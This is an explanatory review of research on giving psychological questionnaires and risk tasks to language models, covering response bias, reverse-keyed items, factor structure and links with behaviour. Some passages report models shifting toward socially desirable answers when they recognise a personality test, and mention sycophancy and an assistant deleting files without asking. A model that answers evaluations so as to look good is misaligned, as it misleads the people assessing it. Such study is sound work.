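In a group of people who differ mainly in neuroticism, those with high forward means have low reverse means, so the correlation ρ between the two is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, the two means rise together and ρ is positive. When there are enough items for noise to be negligible,

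ρ = (variance of b − variance of θ) / (variance of b + variance of θ)

and the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ) / 2. For neuroticism, Meyer and colleagues found a ρ of −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, which gives bias shares of 0.09 and 0.84. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% of the variation between models. Without the five models that never changed their answer, ρ was still between 0.55 and 0.74, or a bias share of roughly 78% to 87%.

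The 84% share means that models differ much more in bias than in neuroticism, not that 84% of a model's neuroticism score is bias. This could also happen if developers had trained all the models to be equally calm, but then the trait estimates should cluster at the calm end of the scale. Most of them are near the midpoint, where a respondent's estimate would also fall if its answers had nothing to do with neuroticism.

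The equations assume that bias affects forward- and reverse-keyed items equally. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which compares language models with human survey respondents, casts some doubt on this assumption. Several models gave answers close to the human ones on forward-keyed items, and almost all of the shift came from the reverse-keyed items. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that these models mishandle reversed and negated statements.

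Misreading reverse-keyed items can distort the trait estimate. Suppose a calm model answers 2 to "I worry about things" and also answers 2 to "I keep my cool" because it misreads that item as another statement of anxiety. The equations return a θ of 3 and a b of −1, even though the model is calm and misread the second item. Meyer and colleagues checked one version of this objection by leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, and the correlations changed by at most 0.08. Negation is therefore not the explanation, but a model can also misread a reversed item that contains no negation.

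Some models lean towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the bias is not just the human habit of agreeing, and it is hard to explain by general training towards agreeableness. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". It also describes a 2025 study by Braun in which models asked about legal texts in English leaned towards "no".

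A model's bias was fairly stable across questionnaires, but less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. The lasting difference between models is therefore in how they use an answer scale.

### Why biased answers look reliable

Bias can also produce a high Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a test's internal consistency. If models differ only in bias on ten forward-keyed items, and those differences make the raw answers to any two items correlate at 0.3, alpha is 3 / 3.7, or 0.81, which most researchers would consider good.

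Now suppose five of the items are reverse-keyed. After the scorer flips those five, the 20 pairs with the same keying still correlate at +0.3, but the 25 mixed pairs correlate at −0.3. The average correlation is about −0.03, and alpha falls to −0.48.

Meyer and colleagues found much the same. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, with alphas between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced tests the correlation was close to zero, and on one behavioural task alpha was −0.52. Across the 29 tests, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' apparent consistency and at −0.41 with people's. People were less consistent than the models on the unbalanced tests but more consistent on the balanced ones.

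A researcher who chose tests for models by alpha would therefore tend to choose those worst at separating trait from bias.

The pattern held in ten versions of the procedure, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. Meyer and colleagues varied whether the model had access to earlier items, whether they read its answer or its internal probabilities, and whether the scale ran in the usual direction. Reversing the scale for every item does not help, because a habit of picking one end still pushes all the answers the same way. Reversing it for only half the items might help, and would take much less work than writing new items, but the researchers have not tried it.

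### Are better models less biased?

Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), the larger ones were slightly less biased, but the correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.25) and none was statistically significant. The ten proprietary models, from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, were less biased than the open ones. Their bias was as large as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and in between on neuroticism.

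The researchers also scored each model twice on 14 of the tests, once from the forward-keyed items and once from the reverse-keyed ones. On the bias index they calculated from these scores, the proprietary models averaged 0.23, the open models 0.48 and "the average human" 0.09. The human figure understates people's bias because the researchers averaged people's answers before calculating it, so one person's preference for high numbers cancelled another's for low numbers. They justify the averaging as a way to remove random noise, which the models' answers did not contain. But it also removes lasting individual biases, so the comparison with the median person is fairer.

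The models were more biased on the risk tests (0.51) than on the personality tests (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest this is because the training text contains more about personality questionnaires and how people answer them.

One of the risk tests, a set of choices between described gambles, is hard to interpret because the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. Many people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. If the risky option is B for gains and A for losses, a model with this human pattern picks A every time, as would a model that simply prefers the letter A.

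The study has other limits, which its authors point out. They treated each model as a single respondent in its default state, without persona prompts. They set the temperature to zero, so they saw only each model's most likely answer, though they doubt that sampling would change much. Ten proprietary models are too few for the usual statistical tests, and all ten date from spring 2026 or earlier.

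### What this means for the Holt–Laury list

The safe option on the Holt–Laury list is always A, so the list has no reverse-keyed items, and a preference for the letter A would look exactly like risk aversion. This is an inference from the list's design, since Meyer and colleagues do not report a bias estimate for it.

Suppose a model picks the option with the higher expected value, except that it picks A whenever the two values differ by less than $0.20. In decision 5, option B is ahead by only $0.175, so the model picks A and makes five safe choices in total, which Holt and Laury's table labels "slightly risk averse". If a researcher swaps the two options so that the risky one is A, the same rule makes the model pick the risky option in decision 4. It now makes three safe choices and counts as "risk loving". The average of the two versions is four, the risk-neutral score. With a threshold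 of $0.55, the two scores would be six and two.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that a preference for a label or position has the most effect on close decisions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave models choices between investments. The order of the options never decided the choice in 1,260 comparisons where one investment was better in every respect. It decided 14% of choices when a higher return came with more risk, and 42% when the two investments were about equally attractive to the model. The score on the Holt–Laury list depends mostly on decisions of these last two kinds.

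*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI shopping assistants, found that models chose the first product in 56% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when there was little else to base the choice on. Models can also prefer the letter A without preferring whatever comes first. *GYROval* cites a study of 43 models in which the preference for A persisted after the researchers shuffled the options. On the Holt–Laury list, the safe option is labelled A and comes first, so either preference would favor it.

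Option order does not affect the answers of some recent models, at least on simple gambles. When Mikaelson and colleagues changed which option came first in their 20-token gamble, the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 did not change. Those of Claude Opus 5 shifted by 0.95 tokens, about as much as they had when it chose more cautiously on behalf of a human user.

Mazyaki and colleagues asked models for a row number, so a preference for the letter A matters less in their experiment. But a higher number always meant more caution, so a model that favours high numbers would still look risk averse. If constant, this bias would mostly cancel out in MoRA, which compares two prompts on the same list, but not in DHRA, which compares the model's answers with people's.

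To check for this, a researcher could reverse the list, starting with the decision in which the higher payment is certain, and ask for the row where the model first picks the safe option. More caution then means a lower number. The reversed list might also help explain why DeepSeek-chat took more risk when told to avoid it. If that model associates caution with low numbers, the same instruction should make its answers more cautious on the reversed list.

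### Socially desirable answers

Balanced keying does not remove every distortion. A respondent who wants to make a good impression disagrees with "I worry about things" and agrees with "I keep my cool", as a calm person would. In Meyer and colleagues' equations, the wish to make a good impression changes θ but not b.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far models can shift their answers to look good. They wrote 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer 60 statements as each persona. One instruction asked for honest answers and another for answers that give "a really good impression". For each model and trait, they divided the average shift between the two conditions by the standard deviation of the shifts across personas. All 45 shifts were in the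 desirable direction and statistically significant.

They then tried a forced-choice format, in which the respondent says which of two statements is more accurate and by how much. The two statements describe different traits but are almost equally desirable. For example, "Worry about things" is paired with "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas", and both rate about 2.7 for desirability on a scale from 1 to 9. Someone who wants to look good therefore has no reason to prefer either. In this format, only four of the 45 shifts remained significant.

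Ordinary scoring would not work because a choice that raises the score on one trait lowers it on another, so nobody could score high on all five. The researchers instead used a statistical model in which each answer depends on how much better one statement fits the persona than the other. They took the desirability ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ratings of 100 adjectives correlated at 0.95 with people's.

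Estimated profiles usually matched the assigned personas less closely with this format than with ordinary ratings, though most correlations stayed above 0.5. This may be partly because the format produced 30 answers instead of 60.

Telling a model to make a good impression is much like telling it to love risk, so the experiment mainly shows that models can follow such instructions. It cannot show how much they adjust their answers to look good when nobody asks them to. Okada and colleagues call the experiment a stress test, and cite earlier work in which models recognised that they were taking a personality test and shifted towards a more desirable profile without being told to.

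Consistent with this, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models described themselves as more agreeable, conscientious, open and extraverted, and as less neurotic, narcissistic and manipulative. Some of their scores were outside the usual human range. Meyer and colleagues found most models near the midpoint, but half of the open models they tested had about 7.5 billion parameters or fewer.

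Developers train assistants to be helpful and polite, so a model that rates itself as agreeable may be describing its behaviour correctly. But it could get the same questionnaire score if it had only learned which answers people approve of.

### Questionnaires that models already know

Psychologists have published and discussed the standard questionnaires for decades, so a model's training text probably contains the items and explanations of how to score them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests 21 models' knowledge of four of these questionnaires, which measure the Big Five, personal values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

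The models could rarely recite the items. Some paraphrased them, and others refused on copyright grounds. When the researchers removed the most important word from an item, the models supplied it 41% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. Almost all models correctly identified the trait each item measures. When the researchers asked for the answer that would produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.11 points, compared with an average of 0.44 across all 21 models.

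Han and colleagues count all of this as contamination, but someone who has never seen a personality questionnaire also knows that a talkative person is extraverted, and could work out how to answer if asked to look introverted. Filling in the missing words is better evidence of contamination, because nothing in "I see myself as someone who is ___" points to "reserved", the word that completes one of the Big Five items. Comparing the other results with results on newly written items would show how much of them comes from memory.

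It is also unclear how much knowing the scoring rules affects a model's ordinary answers. When Han and colleagues asked GPT-5 how to score each response, including responses to reverse-keyed items, it made almost no errors. Yet in Meyer and colleagues' tests, forward- and reverse-keyed items still produced noticeably different profiles for GPT-5.4, a later model in the same series, so this knowledge evidently did not make its answers consistent.

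None of the four questionnaires measures risk aversion. The Holt–Laury list, which does, is at least as recognisable as they are because its four payments are always the same. A similar test could ask models to complete the list from its first row.

### Wording, personas and earlier answers

Tosato and colleagues studied how much a model's answers change when the questionnaire stays essentially the same. Their study, PERSIST, put the items of two personality questionnaires in 250 different orders, rephrased each item in 100 ways, and varied the persona and the conversation. Most of the tests ran at temperature zero, where a model should always give the same answer to a question asked in isolation. Item order could therefore affect the answers only because earlier questions and answers remained in the conversation.

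Changing the order alone changed the answers. They varied less in larger models, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. A model would have a standard deviation of 0.3 if it answered 2 in nine orders out of ten and 3 in the tenth. If such changes are independent across items, averaging nine items reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. But if one early answer shifts all the later ones in the same direction, averaging reduces it much less.

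Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters more variable and the four larger models less variable. Rephrasing had a clear effect beyond that of reordering only in the four larger models. This suggests, though from only four models, that large models use their earlier answers to stay consistent but still react to the wording of each item.

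Reasoning before answering generally made the models less consistent. Tosato and colleagues think this is because the reasoning leads to different conclusions on different runs. Most of the models also became more confident, assigning higher probabilities to each answer they gave, so a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it will give the same answer again.

Models' answers varied less when they were prompted to play a Buddhist monk and more when they were prompted to play a person with schizophrenia. The researchers also rewrote the questionnaires to suit language models, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers varied just as much. Items about human feelings are therefore probably not the main cause of the variation, although nobody has validated the rewritten versions.

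Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, which consists of questionnaire answers. They also did not test people with the questions in different orders, so there is no human figure to compare with the 0.3.

The newest models give stable answers about lotteries, which makes a general defect less likely. Mikaelson and colleagues found that stability depended on the question. In stories where a bad result had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing, small changes to the prompt shifted the models' answers by 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. In stories where a bad result just meant less of something, such as revenue, the shift was 0.15 to 0.24. They suggest that answers are stable when a single rule determines them, whether the rule is to maximise the expected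 value or never to let the bridge close. An item such as "I worry about things" gives a language model no obvious rule to apply, so its answer can depend more on the wording and on whatever came before.

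## Do the scores have their human structure, and do they predict behaviour?

Even if a language model answered a neuroticism questionnaire consistently and without response bias, its score could mean something different from a person's. Psychologists average the answers to items about worry, nerves and sadness because people who agree with one tend to agree with the others. They also have evidence that the average correlates with differences in how people behave. Researchers have looked for both patterns in language models, with mostly discouraging results.

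### What factor analysis does

Factor analysis looks for a small number of factors, or unobserved dimensions, that could explain why the answers to some items rise and fall together. Each item has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the answer depends on it. If two items have nothing in common except one factor, the correlation between them is the product of their (standardised) loadings:

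correlation = λ₁ × λ₂

Suppose items about worry, nerves and sadness have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on neuroticism. Worry and nerves should then correlate at 0.56, worry and sadness at 0.48, and nerves and sadness at 0.42. The researcher sees only the correlations and estimates the loadings from them.

For items from two different traits, the product also includes φ, the correlation between the two factors:

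correlation = λ₁ × λ₂ × φ

If every item loads 0.7 on its trait, two items of the same trait correlate at 0.49. Two items of different traits correlate at only 0.10 if φ, the correlation between the traits, is 0.2, but at 0.45 if φ is 0.92. In the second case, neuroticism items are almost as closely related to the other trait's items as to each other, so there is little reason to treat the two traits as separate.

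In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher infers from the data how many factors there are and which items belong to each. In confirmatory factor analysis, she specifies the structure in advance, such as five factors with ten items each, and checks how closely it reproduces the observed correlations.

Comparing a model's score with a person's makes sense only if the items group in the same way for both. A person who averages 3 on an extraversion scale is probably moderately talkative and moderately fond of parties, because the two go together in people. If they do not go together in models, a model might also average 3 by answering 5 to every item about talking and 1 to every item about parties, and it would have little in common with the person. Tests of measurement invariance therefore start by checking that the items group in the same way. Passing this check, like a high alpha, does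 not show what the items have in common, so a factor in models need not be the human trait.

Like Cronbach's alpha, factor analysis uses correlations across respondents, so it needs a sample. Jung and colleagues decided against using either method on models because it is unclear how to construct such a sample. Other researchers have constructed their samples in very different ways, which affects what their results mean.

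### The first tests

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave language models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire from the IPIP. The models often agreed with both an item and its opposite, such as being introverted and being extraverted, which people rarely do. Their answers also did not reproduce the five factors found in human samples.

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared 401 sets of answers from each of three OpenAI models with the answers of 365 people in Britain. They drew a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each set so that the same model would give varied answers. They used two questionnaires, the HEXACO-60 and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale. The HEXACO-60 measures six traits, including honesty-humility. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale has items such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt". Its developers published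 it in December 2021, after the training data of two of the three models ended, so those two could not have memorised it.

None of the models produced the expected structure. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every set, so those items could not correlate with any others. On the dark scale, the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had too little in common to justify looking for factors. On the HEXACO-60, the confirmatory analysis for GPT-3.5 Turbo produced correlations between factors above 1, which is impossible, and the analysis for GPT-4 never reached a solution. People's answers fitted the six-factor structure only moderately well, and an exploratory analysis suggested seven factors, but most items grouped as the theory predicts.

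Peereboom and colleagues suggest that the traits may not exist in the models, but their sample gives this only limited support, because every "respondent" was the same model. Items correlate in a human sample because people differ from each other in lasting ways. If one very extraverted person took the questionnaire 401 times in an afternoon, her answers would vary a little by chance, and factor analysis would probably find no extraversion factor even though she is extraverted. The researchers discuss this problem and choose to treat each model as a population, since it learned from text by many people. Their results show that repeated answers from one model are not like answers from many people. Testing whether the differences between models have a human structure requires a sample of many models.

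### A sample of 244 models

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, used such a sample, with 244 models from 49 families. They first checked whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires suit language models. The original human items were not suitable enough, but items adapted for models could be. They then gave the models the most suitable questionnaire.

Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. The standard deviation between models was therefore about 17% of the total standard deviation (the square root of 0.03), so the scores give very little basis for saying that one model is more extraverted than another.

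The questionnaire may still be accurate, because the models may really be alike. Developers train them on similar text to be similar kinds of assistant. But people usually give models a personality test to tell them apart, and a questionnaire that finds almost no differences is of little use for that.

The factor structure result is harder to explain as a real similarity between models. Four of the five traits correlated with each other at 0.92 or more, so they are practically one trait, as in the second case of the example above. Reporting that a model scored high on all four would mean reporting nearly the same finding four times.

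Zierahn and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on socially desirable traits than their base versions. The merged factor might therefore be a tendency to give answers people approve of, rather than one of the Big Five. If tuning strengthens this tendency more in some models than in others, scores on all the desirable traits will rise together and look like one trait. A general preference for high numbers, which is also not a Big Five trait, would have a similar effect on items keyed in the same direction, as in Meyer and colleagues' study of response bias.

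The researchers conclude that Big Five scores in models do not measure anything equivalent to human personality. The 244 models are less independent than 244 people would be, because models in the same family share much of their design and training. But the study avoids the main weakness of Peereboom and colleagues' sample. The researchers also adapted the items for models, so the results are not simply due to questions about human bodies and feelings.

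### Favourable evidence

Greg Serapio-García and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). According to Jung and colleagues, they found a personality test highly reliable and valid in 8 of 18 models. The scores were more reliable in larger models, and prompts could shape them. The researchers created a sample by putting randomly selected persona descriptions in the prompt. Jung and colleagues object that the results may depend on which personas were selected.

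Scores also appear to be stable over time. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* ("Does artificial intelligence have a personality?") describes a study at Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz in which seven models answered Big Five questionnaires twice, one day apart. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.88, about the usual figure for people. In a person, a high correlation means that a day's events and moods made little difference. Ordinary use does not retrain a model overnight, so the same result mostly shows that its answers vary little by chance.

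Li, Lin and colleagues tested a questionnaire about shopping instead of personality, in *AI Psychometrics: Evaluating the Psychological Reasoning of Large Language Models with Psychometric Validities*. Its 13 items cover whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to buy from Amazon again. According to the technology acceptance model, a theory of why people adopt new technology, usefulness and ease of use should both predict the intention to buy.

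Changing the temperature or the random seed produced too little variation for statistical analysis, so the researchers started each run with a randomly chosen item and a random answer. The model then answered the remaining items in random order, seeing all the earlier answers. They did this 500 times for each of four models and gave the same questionnaire to 248 people. The coefficients in the last rows of the table measure how strongly usefulness and ease of use predict intention when the analysis includes both predictors.

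| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, usefulness | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Alpha, ease of use | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Alpha, intention to buy | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Variation in intention explained | 18% | 44% | 20% | 37% | 60% |
| Coefficient of usefulness | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Coefficient of ease of use | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

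The models met nearly all the criteria that Li and colleagues set. The exception was LLaMA-2, which had a loading of 0.48 on one intention item, just below the usual minimum of 0.50. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 did better than the older models from the same companies.

Some of the consistency comes from the procedure. If the random first answer is a 6 for "It is easy to understand product recommendations", a model that continues the conversation sensibly will also give a high answer to "It is easy to understand how to use product recommendations". All 13 items are forward-keyed, so a habit of repeating high or low numbers would also raise alpha. Such a habit cannot fully explain the consistency, though, because the three constructs correlated at only 0.23 to 0.67.

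The models also resemble people less closely than the researchers' summary suggests. Among the people, ease of use mattered about three times as much as usefulness, while usefulness mattered more in all four models. The researchers still count the result as a success because both coefficients are positive and significant in every sample. Li and colleagues also call the 44% figure for GPT-4o "predictive validity", but no model bought anything, and the figure means only that answers to some items predicted answers to other items on the same questionnaire.

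### Predicting one questionnaire from another

In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) tested a more demanding skill. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires (16 subscales in total) on subjects such as empathy, loneliness, life satisfaction and the Big Five. They gave a language model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer the other six as that student. They repeated this for every student and every questionnaire, on 14 Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters.

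For each pair of subscales, they then correlated the model's predicted scores on one with the students' real scores on the other, and compared the result with the correlation in the students' own answers. The larger models better reproduced the human pattern, including which subscales correlate positively and which negatively, but they also exaggerated it. Llama 8B Instruct had a slope of 1.35, so where two human correlations differed by 0.20, the model's differed by about 0.27. The smallest models had slopes near 0.5, so they understated the pattern.

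Random error doesn't seem to fully explain why the correlations between questionnaires are stronger for the model than for people. Such error weakens correlations, and people's answers may contain more of it than the model's, as earlier researchers suggested for a similar result. But when Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations for measurement error, the slopes of the models with at least 7 billion parameters were still between 1.19 and 1.39.

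Part of the remaining exaggeration may come from the task itself. Suppose a statistician predicts students' loneliness from their extraversion alone, with a straight line. Loneliness and extraversion might correlate at only −0.4, because many other things also make people lonely, but her predictions correlate with extraversion at −1 because they depend on nothing else. With several predictors, the best linear prediction exaggerates each predictor's correlation with the outcome by a factor of 1/R, where R is the correlation between the predictions and the real scores. If R is 0.7, the factor is 1.43. Correcting for measurement error doesn't remove this effect, because the predictions also miss real differences between students. We should therefore expect even a good predictor to exaggerate correlations, so exaggeration isn't necessarily a sign of stereotyping.

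Hsu and colleagues also looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. For each subscale, they compared the activations for imaginary people with the highest and lowest possible scores, which gave them a direction for that subscale. In Qwen 14B Instruct, the similarities between these directions matched the human correlations fairly well (r = 0.66). In the seven base models, the match was 0.14 or lower. Yet the base version of Qwen 14B exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28, so the behaviour does not seem to depend on this match. In the conference abstract, Hsu and colleagues conclude that models encode "structured representations aligned with psychological constructs". In the full paper, they say more cautiously that their results do not show that these directions produce the answers.

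### Simulating people and having a trait

A clinical psychologist could probably do this task too. From a student's answers about loneliness, she might guess that he isn't very satisfied with his life. Her guesses for 272 students would correlate much as their real answers do, but that wouldn't be evidence about whether she is lonely herself.

Correlations could not provide that evidence, because they don't change when every score shifts by the same amount. If a model rated every student one point less lonely, its predictions would correlate with the students' scores exactly as before. So even a perfect match with the human pattern would not show the model's own level of loneliness, or whether it has one. The differences between respondents came from the students, whereas in Serapio-García's sample they came from the persona descriptions, and in Li and colleagues' sample they started from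 a random number.

The default assistant may also be a character that the model plays. If so, the model's knowledge of how human traits go together could shape the assistant as it shapes a simulated student, and a questionnaire could then describe the assistant's character. This is plausible, and it can be tested by checking whether questionnaire scores predict the letters the assistant writes or the advice it gives, since a character that exists only on questionnaires should affect neither.

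### Sexism, racism and morality

Jung and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with such tasks for 17 models. They treated each model as one individual and chose a task for each questionnaire:

- For sexism, the models rated statements such as "Women are too easily offended" and wrote reference letters for men and women. The researchers counted stereotypical words that can affect hiring.
- For racism, the models answered a questionnaire about attitudes to Black Americans and recommended neighbourhoods to people moving to large American cities. The researchers checked whether white users got recommendations for better-off areas than Black users with otherwise identical profiles.
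- For morality, the models answered a questionnaire on five moral foundations, such as care, fairness and authority, and advised people on everyday dilemmas. GPT-4o judged which foundations the advice supported.

The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. Most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 Americans when the researchers rephrased the items. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency more. Llama 3.1 8B then gave the same answer to only 28% of the racism items, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 19% of the sexism items.

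The scores also correlated with each other as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (correlation 0.47). Models with higher scores for valuing authority tended to score higher on "benevolent" sexism, which treats women as pure and in need of protection (0.43), and those with higher scores for valuing fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). These figures are imprecise because there were only 17 models. The approximate 95% confidence interval for 0.47 runs from about zero to 0.77, and the one for −0.37 includes zero.

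The link with behaviour was much worse. For sexism and racism, questionnaire scores had weak to strong negative correlations with behaviour on the tasks, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. For morality, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with phrases that hiring researchers associate with stereotypes about women, such as "Her warm and generous spirit".

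Jung and colleagues think items on sensitive subjects may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Their results on racism fit this explanation, since the larger models within a family tended to get lower racism scores but gave more unequal housing recommendations. Larger models may be better at recognising which opinions to reject, and may also know more about Chicago's neighbourhoods. Size would then produce a negative correlation between racism scores and unequal recommendations, even if the two were not directly connected. Whatever the reason, a company that used the questionnaire to choose the least biased model would probably choose badly.

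The study has only one task per construct, and the tasks are open to dispute. Calling a woman warm in a reference letter is different from believing that women want to control men, and another task might give a different result. But the researchers chose this task because, in people, higher sexism scores go with worse evaluations of female job applicants. The correlations come from 16 of the 17 models, because one could not follow the task instructions.

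### Questionnaire profiles and generated text

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied which traits and values are strongest within each of eight open models. (This is a different team from the Song and colleagues who compared lottery choices in four cities.) They gave each model two questionnaires on the Big Five and two on ten basic values, such as benevolence and power, and compared the results with what the model was likely to write to users.

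For the second part, they used 104 real questions from chatbot conversations and advice columns, each with five possible responses. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar the responses were to their own thinking and had filled in personality and values questionnaires. If the people who identified with a response tended to score high on agreeableness, for example, the response counted as agreeable. Song and colleagues calculated the probability each model gave to each response, and averaged the logarithms of these probabilities for each trait or value. This gave every model a second profile, which they compared with the first by rank.

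| Average rank correlation | Values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Generated text and the longer questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Generated text and the shorter questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The figures for single models are too noisy to interpret on their own. With only five traits, random orderings produce a correlation of 0.9 or stronger, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. Qwen3-235B's generated profile correlated at 0.90 with the longer Big Five questionnaire and at 0.05 with the shorter one. The averages over eight models are more trustworthy, and the gap between the first row and the other two was statistically significant.

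Song and colleagues think that models do well on questionnaires because they can recognise what the items measure. "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" contains an obvious clue to agreeableness, unlike a question about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. Song and colleagues asked seven of the models whether items measured a given trait or value. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.68 to 0.84 on the questionnaires but only 0.10 on the realistic questions. The high questionnaire scores are consistent with evidence from Han and colleagues that most models' training data included the standard questionnaires.

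This would explain why a model's answers to items on the same trait are so similar. On the longer questionnaires, the trait or value an item belonged to explained about half of the variation in a model's answers, compared with the 23% for values and 9% for the Big Five expected by chance. In the generated text, it explained no more than expected by chance.

Song and colleagues take this last result as evidence that the stable dispositions reported in earlier work may not exist. It could equally mean that their second measure is poor. Psychologists would reject a questionnaire whose "agreeable" items were no more alike than randomly chosen ones. The probability of a response also depends on its length and wording, which have nothing to do with agreeableness. Song and colleagues also accepted any response with a strong enough correlation, positive or negative, and their formula does not reverse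 the negative ones. If many were negative, the average would have the same fault as a questionnaire score calculated without reversing the reverse-keyed items. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that questionnaire profiles describe what models write, but it doesn't establish that models have no profile.

The Mainz researchers also found a gap between questionnaire answers and free text, though they measured free text differently. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the seven models differed more clearly in their questionnaire answers than in the personality raters inferred from their written self-descriptions.

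### Do personas change more than the questionnaire?

Song and colleagues also told seven models to play people of different ages, genders, education levels and political views, and compared the changes in the models' values with differences between real people in the European Social Survey. On the longer values questionnaire, 62 of 80 changes were in the same direction as in people, but the changes were about three times too large. They were particularly accurate for young, old and left-wing personas. In the generated text, 40 of 80 changes were in the right direction, which is the number expected by chance.

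The two prompts used to calculate MoRA change a model's answers on the Holt–Laury list, but the values results suggest that a prompt can produce large, sensible changes on a test without comparable changes in ordinary responses. Song and colleagues did not study risk, and an instruction to be careful may affect advice about savings more than the persona of an 80-year-old affects advice about a cinema outing. Still, anyone relying on a high MoRA should check whether the prompts also change the model's advice.

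### Self-reports and risk taking

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Pengrui Han and colleagues (not the Han and colleagues who studied contamination) found discrepancies between models' measured personality and their behaviour in tasks, including tests of risk taking and of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Instruction tuning made the models' trait scores more stable and the correlations between them more human-like, but these improvements did not guarantee that the scores would predict behaviour.

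People also show a gap of this kind in risk taking. Frey and colleagues found that people's self-reports barely correlate with their choices in behavioural tasks, as did Bagaïni and colleagues, so a model that takes the riskier lottery after a cautious self-report is no different from people in this respect. Ouyang and colleagues did find some agreement between the labels that models chose for themselves and their choices in four risk tasks.

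Researchers have evidence for people's self-reports that they lack for models'. People's reports of their own impulsivity, for example, predict real outcomes better than tasks do, so psychologists can defend a questionnaire even when its results differ from those of a lottery task. To defend models' self-reports, researchers would need to show that they also predict real outcomes, such as how often an assistant with access to a user's files deletes something without asking, or how much of a user's savings it moves into shares when the user has not mentioned risk.

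## Can a model's risk attitude be read or changed from the inside?

A psychologist has to judge how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by what that person says or chooses. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), researchers can also inspect the calculation behind each choice. They can change that calculation, temporarily while the model is running or permanently through more training, and check whether the model becomes more cautious.

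### Word probabilities as utilities

Before a language model produces a word, it calculates a score, or logit, for every word and piece of a word it knows. It turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. If A and B are the only possible answers,

P(A) = e^(u_A/τ) / (e^(u_A/τ) + e^(u_B/τ))

where u is the logit and τ the temperature. With logits of 2 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the model answers A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time. Only the difference between the logits matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same result.

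Economists have long used the same formula for people. In the random utility model, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, each option has a fixed utility plus a random amount that changes each time, and a person picks the option with the higher total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, this formula gives the exact probability of each choice. Economists can't observe a person's utilities, so they have to estimate them from many choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster point out that the logits in an open model correspond to the utilities, and that anyone can read them.

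This equivalence is exact, but it holds for every word a model produces, including "salt" or "pepper" in a recipe, so it can't show that a model has preferences about risk. Showing that would also require the logits to behave as utilities should when the options change.

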